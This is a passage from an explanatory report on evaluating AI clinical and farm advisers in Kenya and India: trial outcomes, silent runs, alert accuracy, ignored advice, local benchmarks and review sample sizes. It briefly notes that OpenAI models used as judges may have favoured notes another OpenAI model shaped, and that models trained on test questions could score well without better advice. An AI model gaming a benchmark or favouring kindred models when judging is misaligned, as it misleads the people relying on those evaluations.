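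The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinician had the assistant and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were distributed differently across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, saw 23 per cent of the patients in the assistant group but 9 per cent of the others.

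The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2 to 1 per cent, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the assistant's effect is between 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients and one more. Six Kenyan family physicians again rated the notes, diagnoses and treatment plans as better with the assistant. But it made no clear difference to whether clinicians used antibiotics correctly, or to how they diagnosed high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

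A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the assistant had helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed. Such cases may matter a great deal but be too rare to affect an average. According to Agweyu and colleagues, measuring a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Running silently beside local practice

Developers can run a system silently to look for mismatch before anyone acts on its advice. The system produces its usual answers, but the people doing the work cannot see them. Penda did this for the comparison group in the 2025 study, recording the alerts its clinicians would have received.

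Agreement with local doctors says little about who is right, as the Watson studies showed, so someone has to judge the disagreements. Korom and colleagues checked whether the assistant's final alert on each part of a visit matched the physicians' ratings, using visits from both groups:

| Final alert | Visits with a diagnosis error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in tests |
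|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

Alerts about diagnosis and treatment were informative, because errors were about twice as common after a red alert as after a green tick. For tests, the physicians found errors equally often whatever the colour, so the alerts were uninformative. A developer who learned this from a silent run could fix or remove the test alerts before they interrupted anyone. The table also shows that relying on the green tick is risky, since a third of the treatment plans that received one contained an error.

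Running an assistant silently, with its advice hidden from clinicians, raises an ethical problem once the advice is good enough to help. In the comparison group, the system raised several red alerts about a young adult with chest pain, who later died. Penda judged that acting on them might have prevented the death. A hospital could reduce this risk by having a senior clinician watch the most urgent alerts, though this would weaken the comparison.

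### Ignored advice and its causes

If people see advice and ignore it, the advice may not fit their situation. Most Kenyan farmers who declined the official maize package had good reason to. In the clinics, the reasons for ignoring advice were more mixed.

User ratings did little to help identify harmful advice. Clinicians rated 31 per cent of the first version's answers, and 99.5 per cent of those ratings were positive. In Agweyu and colleagues' safety review, clinicians who received helpful advice about a risky plan acted on it less than a quarter of the time, but 58 per cent of the harmful recommendations appeared at least partly in the final notes. This may be because the assistant had sometimes merely endorsed a clinician's mistake, which would have stayed in the notes even if the clinician had never read the answer. The difference therefore may not mean that bad advice was more persuasive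 than good advice.

For the second version, Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. This share began at 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, then fell to 20 per cent among clinicians who could see the alerts. Korom and colleagues list three possible reasons for an unresolved alert: the clinician did not see it, did not read it or chose not to follow it. Faster software would help with the first, fewer alerts might help with the second, and only the third might mean that the advice was bad.

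Some clinicians did describe bad advice. One received red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited up everything taken by mouth. Others said the assistant still departed from Kenyan guidelines on meningitis and heart attacks, or recommended drugs that a small clinic does not have.

In most cases, though, the clinicians should have followed the alerts. The physicians in the randomised trial reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 per cent of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians had followed 195 in full and the other 805 partly or not at all. The physicians judged the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 195 cases in which clinicians followed the alert in full, they would also include 521 of the other 805.

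Penda's decision to rank clinicians by their unresolved alerts could make those alerts less useful for finding mismatch. A clinician who knows that an alert is wrong can ignore it and get a worse ranking, or change the notes until it goes away. The physicians' ratings suggest that much of the improvement was real. But an organisation that wants to learn from ignored advice would do better to ask clinicians for a reason, such as "not in stock" or "patient cannot pay". If the same reason kept appearing beside the same drug, someone could correct the prompt.

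### Questions written by local people

A test made in one country can miss problems in another. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* cites a study in which models performed differently on African medical questions than on questions from American exams. The difference is probably due partly to which diseases are common and what clinics can offer.

In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) drew 507 cases at random from 5,107 written in Kenya and gave them to five models and to Kenyan clinicians. Physicians rated each answer on 11 points, including whether it suited the setting, without knowing its source. Because clinicians answered the same questions, the results can show whether a case is hard for everyone or only for the models.

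Samiksha, an Indian project, goes further by letting communities help decide what counts as a good answer. The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* explains the motive, which is that laboratories in San Francisco, working mainly from English data, shape how chatbots respond to people elsewhere. The project works with Microsoft Research and the Indian organisation Karya, which reports collecting over 20,000 real questions with community members. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes the first version, which covers health. Civil society groups and users influence which questions are chosen and how answers are scored.

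Scoring answers locally matters as much as writing questions locally. Suppose a woman asks what to eat during pregnancy. A doctor might give full marks to an answer that recommends salmon and spinach, while a community health worker might ask whether she can afford the fish and who does the cooking.

A presentation at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, advises developers to build a separate test for each language and culture, and to use AI models as judges only after comparing them with human raters. It also recommends keeping the questions private if important decisions depend on the results, since a model trained on the questions could score well without giving better advice.

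### Testing whether a model asks

When a question leaves out important context, a good response is often to ask for it. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, includes cases that check whether a model does this. OpenAI reports that its models' overall HealthBench score doubled between GPT-4o and a later model, o3, but the overall score can rise even if models get no better at asking for context. A buyer worried about mismatch should therefore check the context-seeking score separately.

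AI Consult provides an example of what such a test should reward. A clinician recorded that a ten-month-old had loose stools but not how often. The tool prompted the clinician for the frequency, because it affects the risk of dehydration, and the clinician added that the child passed a small amount every four to six hours.

The test also has to penalise unnecessary questions, or a model could get full marks by always asking. If 50 cases lack an essential detail and 50 are complete, a model that always asks gets only half of them right. Unnecessary questions are also a problem in practice, since Korom and colleagues warn that clinicians may begin to ignore alerts that appear too often.

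### How many answers to check

Whether the answers come from a silent run, a test or normal use, someone has to decide how many to review. If a share p of answers are mismatched and reviewers check n of them at random, then:

chance of seeing at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of answers are mismatched, 150 random cases have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of including at least one mismatch. In general, reviewers need roughly 3/p cases for a 95 per cent chance, where p is the share of answers that are mismatched. They need more if the mismatch affects only some users. For a group that makes up a tenth of users, it takes about 1,500 random cases to include 150 from that group.

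| Share of answers mismatched | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Random cases needed if the group is a tenth of users |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290 |
| 5% | 59 | 590 |
| 2% | 149 | 1,490 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,990 |

If the records show who belongs to the group, reviewers can avoid most of this work by drawing 150 of the group's cases directly. The safety review of AI Consult shows the risk of not doing so. Only 14 of its 1,469 cases involved patients aged 60 or over, and the physicians found no harmful advice in those 14. But even if older patients received harmful advice as often as everyone else, a sample of 14 would contain none about a third of the time.

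Finding one mismatch shows that there is a problem but not how common it is. Agweyu and colleagues chose 1,500 cases so that they could estimate a rate of 2 per cent to within one percentage point. The standard formula gives the same number:

n = 2 × 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.01² ≈ 1,500

The 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence, and the 2 at the front allows for cases that resemble one another, for instance because the same clinician wrote the notes.

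These figures assume that reviewers recognise every mismatch they see. If they notice only half, reviewing 150 cases gives them a 78 per cent chance of finding a problem that occurs in 2 per cent of cases, and they need about 300 cases to bring that chance back to 95 per cent.

### Staged checks and small trials for farm advisers

AI farm advisers have no equivalent of Penda's panel of physicians. Minkoff, Balasubramanian and colleagues write that there is still no widely accepted way to assess how accurate, relevant or trustworthy these tools are. In May 2026 IFPRI and CGIAR published a proposal to evaluate them at three levels. The first covers whether the model's facts are right and how it handles an ambiguous question. The second covers the whole system, including whether farmers can use it. The third covers the process around it, such as how the organisation manages risks and when human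 experts step in.

The proposal does not require the levels to follow a fixed order, and IFPRI cites Precision Development, an organisation that moves back and forth between them. In one of its checks, farmers often tapped an app's text labels instead of the buttons. The proposal also asks developers to report results separately for women and other groups.

Its suggested measures include ease of use, trust and whether farmers adopt the advice, but not profit. A small trial can measure profit if the effect is large. In Busia, 85 plots over two seasons were enough to show that the official maize package lost money. A developer could ask some farmers to follow an app's advice on one plot and their usual practice on another, then compare what they earned from each. Where the likely effect is small or rare, as in Penda's clinics, a trial this small would mostly measure chance. But any organisation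 that introduces an adviser gradually can choose at random who gets it first, as Penda did, which provides a comparison group for little extra cost.

### Late harms, wide adoption and shared assumptions

Some harms appear after the checking stops. Fourteen days is long enough to see whether a child's fever goes away, but not whether untreated high blood pressure leads to a stroke. New seed can look good at harvest but leave the farmer with too little straw or more pests the next season. An adviser may also change the skills of the people who use it. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians with the assistant, so they may have been learning from it. However, nobody tested whether they would keep the improvement without it, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on the assistant could erode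 clinicians' skills.

Other effects, like the loss of Bali's shared fallows, arise only when nearly everyone follows the advice. Suppose a plot of maize earns Ksh 40,000 and a plot of onions earns Ksh 50,000. A trial in which 20 farmers switch to onions will find a gain of Ksh 10,000 each. If an app persuades a whole district to switch and the price of onions falls by 30 per cent, each plot earns Ksh 35,000, less than it would with maize. Researchers would have to compare entire markets to detect this. Penda's trials had the same limitation, because clinicians with and without the assistant worked in the same clinics. If the assistant had led to so many referrals that specialists' waiting lists grew, patients in both groups would have waited longer.

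Mismatches are hardest to find when the reviewers would also have overlooked them. Korom and colleagues had two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, repeat the physicians' ratings. The models' ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors (21.5 and 19.1 per cent) than the physicians' ratings did (12.7 per cent). The models may have rated more consistently, or they may have favoured notes that another OpenAI model had helped to shape.

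Local reviewers are better placed, but they can judge only from what the notes record. In the safety review, the Kenyan physicians found that the assistant had failed to adjust for the patient's means or culture in seven of 1,469 cases. In 78 per cent of the cases, however, they saw nothing in the notes that called for an adjustment, and a clinician may not have recorded that a patient could not afford a test. In the 2025 study, patients paid in cash for about 44 per cent of visits, and some of them could have told a reviewer which recommended tests they would skip.
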